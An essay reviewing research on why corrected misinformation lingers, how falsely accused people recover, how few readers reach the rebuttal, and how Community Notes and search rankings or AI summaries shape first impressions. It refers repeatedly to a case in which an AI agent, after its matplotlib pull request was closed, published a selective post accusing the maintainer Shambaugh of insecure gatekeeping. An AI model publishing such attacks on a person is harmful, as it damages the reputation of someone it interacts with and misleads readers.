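The best-known experiments, described by Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) in *Did he or didn’t he?*, use a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that somebody had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read a retraction of that claim. When researchers ask why the fire spread so quickly, participants often still mention the flammable materials.

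The main explanation for why readers keep relying on a retracted claim is that the retraction leaves a gap in their understanding of what happened. If it removes the only cause they know of for a fire, they have to choose between a complete but wrong account and a correct one that leaves the fire unexplained. Many keep using the complete one. The best evidence for this explanation is that readers can stop relying on the retracted claim when the correction offers another cause, such as arson.

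*Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* advises that a correction should explain what really happened as well as reject the false claim. Researchers distinguish a *retraction*, which only states that a claim is wrong, from a *refutation*, which also explains why. Refutations generally work better, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*.

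Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. Chan and colleagues (2017) combined 52 experimental comparisons and found that people who had read a false claim and its correction still differed from people who had read neither by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, a large effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05 between having read a corrected claim and being influenced by it, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both found that some influence remains on average, but the amount evidently depends heavily on which studies are included. Most experiments also use invented claims, and *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may be about 60% less effective against real-world misinformation.

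### Three false stories about John

A false claim about a person might be easier to discard than one about how a fire started, because a fire needs a physical cause, while there are many possible reasons for what a person does. Mickelberg and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each with about 300 Americans.

Participants read 27 short statements about a stranger called John, supposedly from four people who knew him. Most were dull, such as that he liked to sing his favourite song in the car. Two of the three groups also read that John had done something bad, and one of those two later read a retraction. The third group read a neutral statement in place of the accusation. All three groups also read a related fact that fitted the accusation and that nobody retracted. They then rated how likeable John was from 1 to 7. The table shows how much lower his rating was in each group that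 read the accusation than in the group that didn't.

| What John had supposedly done | Related fact | Fall without a retraction | Fall with a retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | He and his wife saw a marriage therapist | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | He and his wife took the dog to the vet with a head injury | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | He enjoys the view now that the tree is gone | 0.69 | None (0.08 higher) |

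After a retraction, the fall was statistically significant only for the dog story. People's answers to questions about what John had done showed the same pattern. Mickelberg and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for continued influence on impressions of people as mixed.

The first two experiments agree more than this suggests, since the retraction repaired about four-fifths of the damage in both. The dog story did twice as much damage as the affair story, so the fifth that remained was also twice as large and easier to detect. Only the retraction of the tree story seems to have worked completely. Across all three experiments, the average remaining fall was 0.13, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.09. Further tests could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. So a retracted accusation may do a little lasting harm to a stranger's reputation, or none.

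Some of the remaining harm could be ordinary doubt about the retraction, which was a single line with no evidence behind it. If readers think there is still a one-in-five chance that John kicked the dog, his rating should fall by a fifth of 1.51 points, or 0.30, which is close to the actual fall of 0.31. The average would be much the same if four in five readers dropped the claim completely and one ignored the retraction. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires a gap in readers' mental picture of John.

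### A student and a researcher who recovered

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, had already found a full recovery from a more serious accusation. Their participants read about an invented university student, and some read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. After a retraction, the accusation had no detectable effect on how people rated his character or what they expected him to do, even when his name suggested a cultural background stereotypically associated with domestic violence. One indirect measure, how people rated his face, showed a hint of lasting harm, but Ecker and Rodricks treat that evidence as tentative.

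A reputation can also recover when an institution has made the accusation. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, told participants that a university ethics committee had demanded the retraction of a psychologist's article because he had reported inconclusive data. Participants rated how much they trusted him, believed his findings and wanted him to receive funding. Some then learned that the accusation was wrong and the article would stand, and everyone rated him again.

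In the second of their two studies, with 358 people, ratings ran from −5 to +5. People who learned that he was innocent raised their average rating from 0.38 to 2.47. Those who had read about the same article but never heard of an accusation gave him 2.27, so his reputation had recovered completely. Those who heard the accusation but not the exoneration still rated him at 0.27. The first study, with 185 people, gave similar results using a real researcher, whose article a journal had in fact retracted. (Participants learned the truth afterwards.)

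Greitemeyer and Sagioglou had expected only a partial recovery, so they are less likely to have designed the study to find a full one. But they list several reasons why real exonerations might work less well. The accusation was vague, while the exoneration was clear and believable. Few participants, if any, worked at a university, where people may condemn misconduct more strongly and find it easier to imagine why somebody would commit it. Participants might also have guessed that researchers would like to see an accused researcher recover. They rated him immediately before and after learning that he was innocent, which may have drawn their attention to the change. People who give repeated ratings tend to put more weight on the latest information, as Stewart's experiment with adjectives showed.

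Mickelberg and colleagues had asked for repeated ratings in four earlier experiments about John and found no continued influence. They suspected that the repeated ratings had hidden the effect, so in the three experiments described above they asked for ratings only at the end. The dog story showed continued influence under the new procedure but not under the old one, which supports their suspicion. The other two stories showed no clear continued influence, so the timing of the ratings can't be the whole explanation.

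### Politicians recover less well

In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) ran three experiments on false claims about politicians and found that the claims did lasting harm even when corrected immediately. In one case, participants read that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, the corrected claim still lowered the candidate's ratings, but only among people who supported the opposing party.

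Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two ways a false accusation could still harm a person's reputation after it is corrected. In the first, which is largely unconscious, the accusation makes a stronger impression than the correction, and a bad feeling about the person remains. This occurred among supporters of both parties. In the second, readers accept that the claim is false but consciously reason that a politician who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. This was more likely when the claim fitted what they already believed about politics.

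Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that false accusations did lasting harm to candidates' reputations even when party loyalty was not a factor. They invented 27 candidates whose biographies gave few clues about their party, and based the accusations on real cases in which fact-checkers had cleared a politician. Each participant read two imitation social media posts about every candidate. For a third of the candidates, the first post made an accusation, such as bribery or electoral fraud, and the second refuted it. For another third, the accusation was not refuted. For the rest, neither post made an accusation.

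Immediately after reading the posts, people rated the wrongly accused candidates about half a standard deviation lower than the candidates nobody had accused. The difference fell to 0.27 within half an hour and was still 0.27 two days later in the second experiment. People were also less likely to choose a wrongly accused candidate when asked which of two they would vote for. The refutations still prevented most of the drop in ratings. Accusations that nobody refuted lowered ratings from their starting level by about 1.3 standard deviations, according to the study's *Supplemental Information (SI)*, compared with less than 0.4 for refuted ones.

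Participants knew these candidates only from a short biography and two posts. A false claim has much less effect on how readers see someone they already know. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 false stories that were circulating during the 2020 American election. The stories lowered people's ratings of their feelings towards the targets by only 0.74 points out of 100, and fact-checks raised those ratings by 0.80, according to the corrected figures in the *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*. Most people who read about the matplotlib dispute knew nothing else about Shambaugh, so in this respect he was more like the invented candidates.

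### What makes an accusation stick

The gap explanation works well for stories about fires but rather badly for accusations against people. If it applied to John, the accusation that best explained its related fact should have had the most lasting effect. In advance tests, people rated how well each accusation fitted its related fact on a scale from 1 to 7. The accusation about the tree scored highest, at 5.60, but left no lasting effect, while the one about the dog scored lowest, at 4.40, and left the clearest effect. Cohen's refutations also explained how each accusation had arisen, from a misunderstanding or a deliberate lie. They should therefore have filled any gap, but the accusations still did some harm.

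An accusation might instead last because it fits what readers already believe about people like the accused. Thorson's results for opposing parties support this, as does an earlier experiment by Mickelberg and others, in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression affected how people judged a hospital patient even after a clear retraction. John belonged to no particular group, which could explain why his reputation mostly recovered. But then the stereotyped name in Ecker and Rodricks's experiment should have slowed the recovery of the student's reputation, and it did not. Cohen's candidates had no obvious party, and Republican and Democratic participants marked them down about equally. That result can still fit this explanation if people distrust politicians in general, although Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

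The effect of disliking a group is also hard to separate from the effect of finding the accusation believable. People who dislike the other party usually believe bad things about its politicians, so Thorson's participants had both reasons to hold on to the claim. An experiment could separate the two effects by using an accusation that seems out of character for a disliked person, but none of these experiments did.

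How serious the accusation is probably matters, since the dog story lowered John's rating much further than the others. But it can't be the only cause, because the student accused of slapping his girlfriend recovered his reputation. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that people may see cruelty to an animal as especially revealing of character, but they call this speculative.

Cohen's participants had to keep track of 27 candidates, which Cohen and colleagues suggest left them less attention for updating each impression. People who said they relied on intuition were more affected by refuted accusations, while older people and those who knew more about how social media works were less affected. The lower ratings were not simply due to forgetting the refutation, because they persisted when the researchers counted only candidates whose posts a participant later recognised correctly.

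An accusation is also harder to correct once people have explained it to themselves. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou describe an experiment by Davies (1997) in which participants learned of an outcome and later learned that it was fictitious. Those who had thought up reasons for the outcome were more likely than the others to keep believing in it, and their reasons still made sense to them after the evidence had gone. Those who had not thought up reasons showed no significant lasting belief.

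The accusation against Shambaugh met only some of these conditions. He was a stranger to most readers, like John, and calling him an insecure gatekeeper is less serious than accusing him of violence. But readers who already thought that programmers were unfairly keeping AI out of their projects had a reason to believe the accusation, and some of them may have seen maintainers as an opposing camp. The agent also supplied reasons for his behaviour, so readers didn't have to think of their own. In Davies's experiment, people who were given explanations fell between those who invented their own and those who had none.

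Shambaugh could fill the gap better than many accused people by explaining that he had closed the request because he had reserved the task for beginners. But he had no institution to clear him, as the university had cleared the researcher, so readers had to decide whether to believe his own account. The issue's label and his earlier description of the task should have helped, because they were independent of his reply. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from whoever made the false claim, so the agent's apology may also have helped him, at least among people who read it.

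### Before, during or after the claim

Corrections might work better if readers saw them first, since they would never have to change their minds. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested this in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), with 2,683 people and 36 news headlines, half of them false. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it beside the headline, and some just after rating the headline's accuracy. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

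| When the tag appeared | Change in wrongly judged headlines a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| Beside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

Brashier and colleagues think the later tag worked best because it acted as feedback. People had already made a judgment, so learning whether they were right made the answer more memorable. Someone who sees "false" first may hardly read the headline, and so have nothing to connect the warning to when the claim comes up again.

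The 25% figure overstates the advantage of a later tag for someone falsely accused, because it covers true headlines as well as false ones. Much of that advantage came from making people more confident in true headlines. For false headlines alone, tags shown after the headline and tags shown beside it reduced belief by similar amounts, and the difference could be due to chance. Tags shown before false headlines were clearly the least effective.

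Later research only partly agrees. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, gave 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19. Some read a warning about common misleading tactics before the article, and others read a refutation after it. Both roughly halved the odds of strongly agreeing with the article's main claim. The refutation was slightly better than the warning at reducing agreement and the wish to share the article approvingly, but no better on the other two measures.

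Bruns and colleagues did not repeat Brashier's experiment exactly. Their early message warned about tactics in general, while the later one answered a specific claim, so the content may explain the difference. They also didn't test people a week later, when Brashier's feedback explanation predicts the largest advantage for correcting a claim afterwards. Later correction does not always have the advantage, since in American experiments on claims of election fraud, information given in advance had somewhat longer-lasting effects than corrections from credible sources.

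In Brashier's experiment, "after" also meant within seconds, while Shambaugh's account appeared a day after the accusation. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might help, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning. But in the studies they combined, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well if they came some time after the false claim. One difference is that readers who are not about to be tested on a claim have longer to repeat and explain it to themselves.

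The effect of a correction fades, no matter when the correction comes. In Coppock's experiments, fact-checks made people 10.5 points less sure of a false claim on a 100-point scale, and about 49% of the effect on beliefs remained a week later. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. (The original article reported 66% and 50%, but those figures were withdrawn in the errata.) Cohen's participants also remembered accusations better than refutations after two days, although the harm to the candidates' ratings had not grown. A falsely accused person may therefore have to clear their name again when the subject returns.

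### When most of the accusation is true

In these experiments about people, every accusation could be corrected with a simple statement, such as that John did not kick the dog or that the committee was wrong about the researcher. The agent's post about Shambaugh was harder to correct because most of its factual statements were accurate, so withdrawing those that the record contradicts would have left most of the post in place.

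The agent's most damaging claims were about Shambaugh's motives, and the record could not show whether they were true. An honest retraction could say only that the agent had no good evidence that he was insecure, which is weaker than saying that he wasn't. Readers who remembered that the project had accepted Shambaugh's speed-up and not the agent's, but didn't know why, could easily infer the same motive again.

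Labels like those Brashier tested might even make a selective account more convincing. In that experiment, "true" tags increased belief in true headlines. A fact-checker who checked the agent's post sentence by sentence would have to mark many sentences as true, and readers could reasonably take this as support for the whole story. The experiment did not test this, since it used separate headlines rather than connected accounts, but the risk follows from judging statements one by one when the problem is what the account leaves out.

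Correcting a selective account depends more on adding the facts it left out than on retracting what it said. The school experiment is the better guide here, because the second article changed many minds even though the first contained no errors. An added fact can also change the meaning of a true statement, as the explanation about beginners does for the agent's comparison of the two speed-ups.

A selective account may be easier to answer than a falsehood, since readers don't have to forget anything or decide that somebody lied. But they have to work out for themselves how the new fact changes what the old ones mean, while a retraction identifies the claim to drop. They also have less warning that anything is wrong, because a reader who checks the agent's figures will find them in the record and may stop there.

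## Do readers on social platforms go on to the other side's account?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers showed people the second account. On a social platform, readers have to open it themselves, and they may not know it exists. Records of what people click, share and vote on give some idea of how many readers open it. None of these records covers a personal quarrel like the one over matplotlib, so they are only a rough guide to what readers do in such a case.

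### Sharing and voting without opening the page

S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, shared between 2017 and 2020. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), they reported that people hadn't clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Sharing without clicking was more common for political content at both extremes, and for content that agreed with the user's own politics.

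Clicks don't reliably show whether someone read an article, since people can click without reading it or may have read it earlier on the newspaper's own site. The study also covers only people who shared something, so it can't show how carefully everyone else reads.

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, studied Reddit, where members post links and vote them up or down, and the votes help decide which posts other people see. For a year from August 2015, 309 Reddit users let a browser extension record their clicks and votes. They voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. Almost a third of voters opened the content or comments before fewer than 20% of their votes, while 17% did so before at least 80%.

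In a dispute, the comments are where someone is most likely to have linked to the other side's account, but participants rarely opened them before voting.

The extension could not detect what people read without clicking, and some posts may have needed no click because the whole joke or piece of news was in the title. It also recorded nothing in private browsing. The participants were volunteers who knew about the recording, which could have made them more careful than usual.

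People who vote or share in this way first learn of a dispute from a headline. The title of the agent's accusation put Shambaugh's name next to the word "gatekeeping". Someone who read only the title learned the charge but none of the facts, not even those the agent had reported accurately.

### Three readers out of 111

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans for about five weeks around the election to measure how often people who had read a false story also read the article that debunked it. An estimated 44% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy news site in that time, and 25% read at least one article on a fact-checking site. But of the 111 participants who had read a story that a fact-checker had debunked, only three (2.7%) also read that fact-check.

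Because so few people were studied, the true share could be as high as about 8%, which is still low. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it, since people spent an average of 64 seconds on articles from untrustworthy sites, compared with 42 seconds on articles from sites that cover serious news. But after only 2% of their visits to untrustworthy sites did they go to Google within 30 seconds, half the rate for news sites.

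The browsing records can't show whether people heard the correction some other way, such as from television, a friend or an ordinary news article. A search made an hour later also doesn't count as a response to the story. A fact-check is a third party's verdict, which may interest people less than a reply from the person accused. The agent's chronology linked to the pull request, while a false news story is unlikely to link to the article that debunks it. The share of the agent's readers who opened the full record could therefore have been well above 3%, but nobody measured it.

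Many readers may never have come across the second account, so low figures like these don't show that the first account steered them away from it. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, studied survey and browsing data from around the 2020 and 2022 American elections. They found that few people had heavily slanted online information diets, yet news reports that questioned claims of election fraud often failed to reach the public. The title suggests that inattention was part of the reason. In *Trust the crowd*, a study of more than seven million users of X (formerly Twitter), mainly the heaviest users engaged with fact-checks. But people who followed partisan news outlets were less likely to follow fact-checkers, so avoidance may play some part.

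### If one reader in ten reads on

To illustrate, suppose 100 people read a one-sided account of a dispute, and ten of them go on to read the other side's. If they respond as in the school experiment, about 88% of those who read only the first account would agree with it, compared with 55% of those who read both. In total, about 85 of the 100 would agree with the first account.

- Of the 90 who stop, 88% side with the first account, which is about 79 people.
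- Of the ten who read on, 55% side with it, which is five or six people.

About 85 of the 100 therefore still side with the first account, only three fewer than if nobody had read on. The number would be 87 if 3% of people read on, and still about 72 if half did.

The calculation assumes that the people who read on are typical. Steering could make them unusual, but ten people are too few to change the total much. If only doubters are curious enough to look further, all ten might come from the 12 who had already rejected the first account, and 88 people would still believe it. If all ten come from the 88 believers, about four would change their minds, leaving 84.

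A more convincing reply doesn't help much either. Even if the other side's account convinced all ten people who read it, about 79 people would still side with the first account. On these numbers, the accused person would gain more from an ordinary reply that half the readers saw than from a perfect one that only a tenth saw.

### How an early crowd adds to the first account

Readers who never reach the other side may still see how other people reacted to the first account. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether such reactions influence later ones. They changed the ratings of randomly chosen comments on an unnamed site similar to Reddit. The experiment lasted five months and involved 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

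One artificial upvote made people 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average, but other users tended to correct artificial downvotes. The boost from an upvote depended on the topic and on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. It occurred partly because people changed their opinions and partly because more people voted, on a site where users already tended to vote positively.

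Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, described the result as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends partly on which votes happened to come first. Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. They concluded that sites need protection against people who use such tactics to influence what others read and recommend.

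Suppose somebody posts the agent's accusation on a forum, and the first few visitors happen to sympathise with it. Their votes give the post a good score, which makes some later visitors more likely to vote the same way, and the site then shows the post to more people. If the first visitors had been sceptical, the post might have disappeared within an hour. Shambaugh's reply would have to go through the same process, starting a day later. Position also matters. Glenski and colleagues found that people were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

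The score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the forum's members voted like the people in Glenski's study, about 73 of the first 100 votes would come from people who had opened neither the accusation nor the comments. Later readers might take all 100 votes as the judgment of people who knew the facts.

The same problem affects Shambaugh's estimate that a quarter of comments sided with the agent. If early comments influence later ones, the comments are not independent judgments, and a few early sympathisers in the right threads could account for much of that share. However, these experiments changed only votes. A first comment can influence readers more than a vote can, toward either side, because it can also supply a missing fact, such as that the task was for beginners.

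### Corrections on the same page

If a platform puts the other side next to the first account, readers don't have to look for it. X does this with Community Notes, short explanations by volunteers that appear under misleading posts. Meta has adopted the same approach, and YouTube and TikTok have tested versions of it.

Volunteers also rate each other's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main formula, which predicts how a person will rate a note:

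predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other three. The note can appear only if iₙ reaches 0.40 and the note passes some other tests.

The formula keeps a note's score, iₙ, low while the note has few ratings. If k people have rated a note, and their ratings are r higher on average than the other terms predict, iₙ is roughly r × k / (k + 9). A well-liked note with an r of 0.6 scores only 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 to reach 0.40. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also delays good notes. In late 2025, X added another scoring method that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

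AI now writes a large share of the notes on X. Outside developers have been able to submit AI-written notes since September 2025, and X also runs its own AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system at X, reports that X's AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in about a year. Since February 2026, X has also let users ask an AI to draft a note, which the AI then improves using volunteers' suggestions, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear.

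Even when AI writes Community Notes faster, the notes still have to wait for ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. But the AI-written notes did not get a verdict significantly sooner than the human-written ones.

### How much spread happens before the note

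Notes usually appear many hours after the post. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anybody proposed a note, and another 7.2 hours before the volunteers reached a verdict. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites research by Chuai and colleagues that found a median of 18.1 hours from post to displayed note. On average, half of a post's reposts happen within about 6.25 hours.

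*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts on which users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check a claim, and measured the time from the first such question to a displayed note. Among the 968 posts that eventually got a note, the median was 7.3 hours. Only 5.7% had a note before anybody asked. The posts had already been up for some time when the question came, so the median time from posting to note was longer than 7.3 hours.

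In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. Notes eventually appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, but whose own notes were never displayed. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than its comparison.

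Over the whole life of the post, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.6% for reposts, 13.3% for likes and 5.5% for views. The paper's averages imply that by the time a note appeared, a post already had about three-quarters of the reposts and nearly 60% of the views it would have had without one. The quickest notes made the most difference, as the table shows. Each row covers a quarter of the posts.

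| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from others in ways that also affect how they spread, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. In the slowest group, views rose by 13.6% after the note, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

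Even though views fall only slightly, a note may still affect which side readers believe, because people who see the post after the note appears see some of the other side without having to click. On the paper's averages, about 37% of the views of noted posts came after the note. That is far more than the 2.7% of readers in 2016 who found the relevant fact-check, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since someone can view a post without reading the note.

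The other 63% of views came too early to include the note. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, this appeared to repeat something X already did. Such messages could reach some of the early readers, provided those readers open them.

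### Posts that never get a note

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that Chuai and colleagues reached two results that seem to conflict. In one study, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%. In the other, the introduction of Community Notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation on the platform. These results can both be true because the first covers only posts that displayed a note, while the second also includes all the posts that never did. If notes halved the spread of one misleading post in 20 and had no effect on the rest, the total would fall by only 2.5%.

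Coverage seems low. Of 857,256 notes that people and AI writers proposed between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or 10.7%. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that notes covered just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The last two figures include only falsehoods that professionals had chosen to check, so coverage of other misleading posts may have been higher or lower.

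Some notes also disappear after they are displayed, because later ratings change the verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of displayed notes, and more often when the post was about politics or health.

A note could answer a selective account like the agent's, because notes can add missing context to a post even when every statement in it is true. "The project had reserved this task for beginners" would easily fit within X's limit of 280 characters. But a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that. A dispute over a charting library might not attract ten raters. The agent also published on its own website, which had no such system, so a note would have helped only people who found the accusation through a post on X.

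Claims also tend to spread to other platforms without their corrections. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of them, in 916 posts. Nearly half of those posts appeared when X already had a note that would have applied.

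## How do search results and AI summaries shape the first impression?

People who hear about a dispute often search for a name instead of following a link. The ranking of the results then affects which account they open first, and an AI summary above the results may give them a version of the story before they open anything.

### The same 30 pages in a different order

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested the effect of search ranking in five experiments for *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, each of the first three had 102 participants from San Diego. Participants read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, said which they preferred, and then researched them on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Smithsonian Magazine reported that more than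 2,000 American volunteers used Kadoodle in all. Everyone was given the same 30 web pages, but for some people one candidate dominated the top results. Epstein and Robertson ran a similar test with more than 2,000 undecided voters in India before the 2014 national election.

In experiments, search rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Google replied that it made no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates. The experiments tested the effect of biased rankings, not whether Google had made such changes.

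The percentages are easy to misread, as a later experiment by Epstein's group shows. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), people without strong beliefs about artificial intelligence had up to 15 minutes to search. One group saw results sorted from one side's best pages to the other's, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. Of the 246 people in the two biased groups, 124 preferred the side their ranking favoured before searching, and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li report a 25% shift, because 155 is 25% more than 124, but the share of people who preferred the favoured side rose by 13 percentage points, from about 50% to 63%.

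By the same measure, the shift was 30.9% for opinions on fracking and 17.8% for opinions on whether people are born gay. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported three more election experiments, with 3,600 people in 39 countries, that repeated the original test and tried ways of weakening the effect. In the repeat, voting preferences shifted by 39.0%. If half the participants had initially preferred the candidate favoured by the search rankings, a shift of that size would have raised the share to about 70%.

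Noticing the bias did not protect people from it. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of participants who noticed it moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. They may have read more of the results. But Brenner's students, who knew they had seen only one side of a lawsuit, also leaned towards that side.

### Ranking matters most when people stop reading

Epstein and colleagues attribute most of this influence to the order of the results. However, their participants had 30 results to read, spread over five pages in the version Epstein and Li describe. Someone who read only the first page saw mostly one side's case, so the apparent effect of order could largely come from not reading the other side's.

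Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the effect of the order of search results from the effect of which results people read. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results, five for each side, on a question such as whether zoos should exist. The most biased ranking put all of one side's results first, while the least biased mixed the two sides. About 70% of participants changed their opinion at least slightly, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between rankings. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking had no effect as if it had one. Exploratory analyses suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined.

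This is useful evidence against a strong order effect, but the main test measured only how far people moved, not in which direction. It would have found no difference between a ranking that pushed everyone a point towards the side at the top and one that left people moving a point in random directions. Participants also had to spend at least two minutes on the page, and they clicked on lower results more often than people usually do.

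Two other experiments fit the idea that ranking affects opinions mainly by changing what people read. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the bias of a list of up to ten results helped predict how far people's opinions moved, but only when they had clicked through to the articles. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found signs that ranking steers what people click on. When the ranking favoured the view people already held, 67% of them clicked on results from both sides. When it favoured the opposite view, 91% did, perhaps because they went further down the list to find something they agreed with.

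If this is right, it matters little whether the accusation against Shambaugh appears just above or just below his reply in search results, but much more if the reply is on the third page. Readers don't all see the same ranking, though, because the results also depend on the words they search for.

### A summary at the top of the page

Search engines answered questions directly well before they added AI summaries. A *featured snippet* is a box above the ordinary results with an answer taken from a web page. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt the position presented in the snippet on a debated topic, and to use its reasoning when they explained their own view.

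An AI summary can combine many pages, so it could give both sides. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what happens when it gives only one. They showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 short results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from the same results. The researchers had instructed it to mention either only the benefits or only the harms.

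The summary added no facts to the rest of the page, but it still moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, in whichever direction it leaned. Each shift was fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects on people's intentions and policy support were less consistent. Taken separately, only the summaries about harms produced a statistically significant change in either.

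Half of the summaries were at the top of the page and half in the middle of the results. The table shows how far each kind moved attitudes from the control group's, calculated from the study's published differences.

| Position of the summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +0.45 | −0.53 | 0.97 |
| Middle | +0.30 | −0.27 | 0.57 |

A summary in the middle of the page affected attitudes less than one at the top, but it still had more than half the effect. The difference was statistically significant for summaries of harms but not of benefits, and position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

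Participants could not click on the results, and the typical person finished the study in under five minutes. Many may have read the summary closely and barely read the results. That is a realistic way to use a search page, but it means the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist if people read both sides carefully. The summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. Most people searching for an unfamiliar maintainer's name would know very little.

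### Summaries before and after reviews

The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues tests the effect of order more clearly, because participants read the material in stages. Each of the 278 people first read the seller's description of a product, then either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale after every stage. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version of each, covering the same features.

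Ratings moved an average of about 0.9 points toward the summary when people read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either order, so putting the summary first left the final rating about half a point closer to it.

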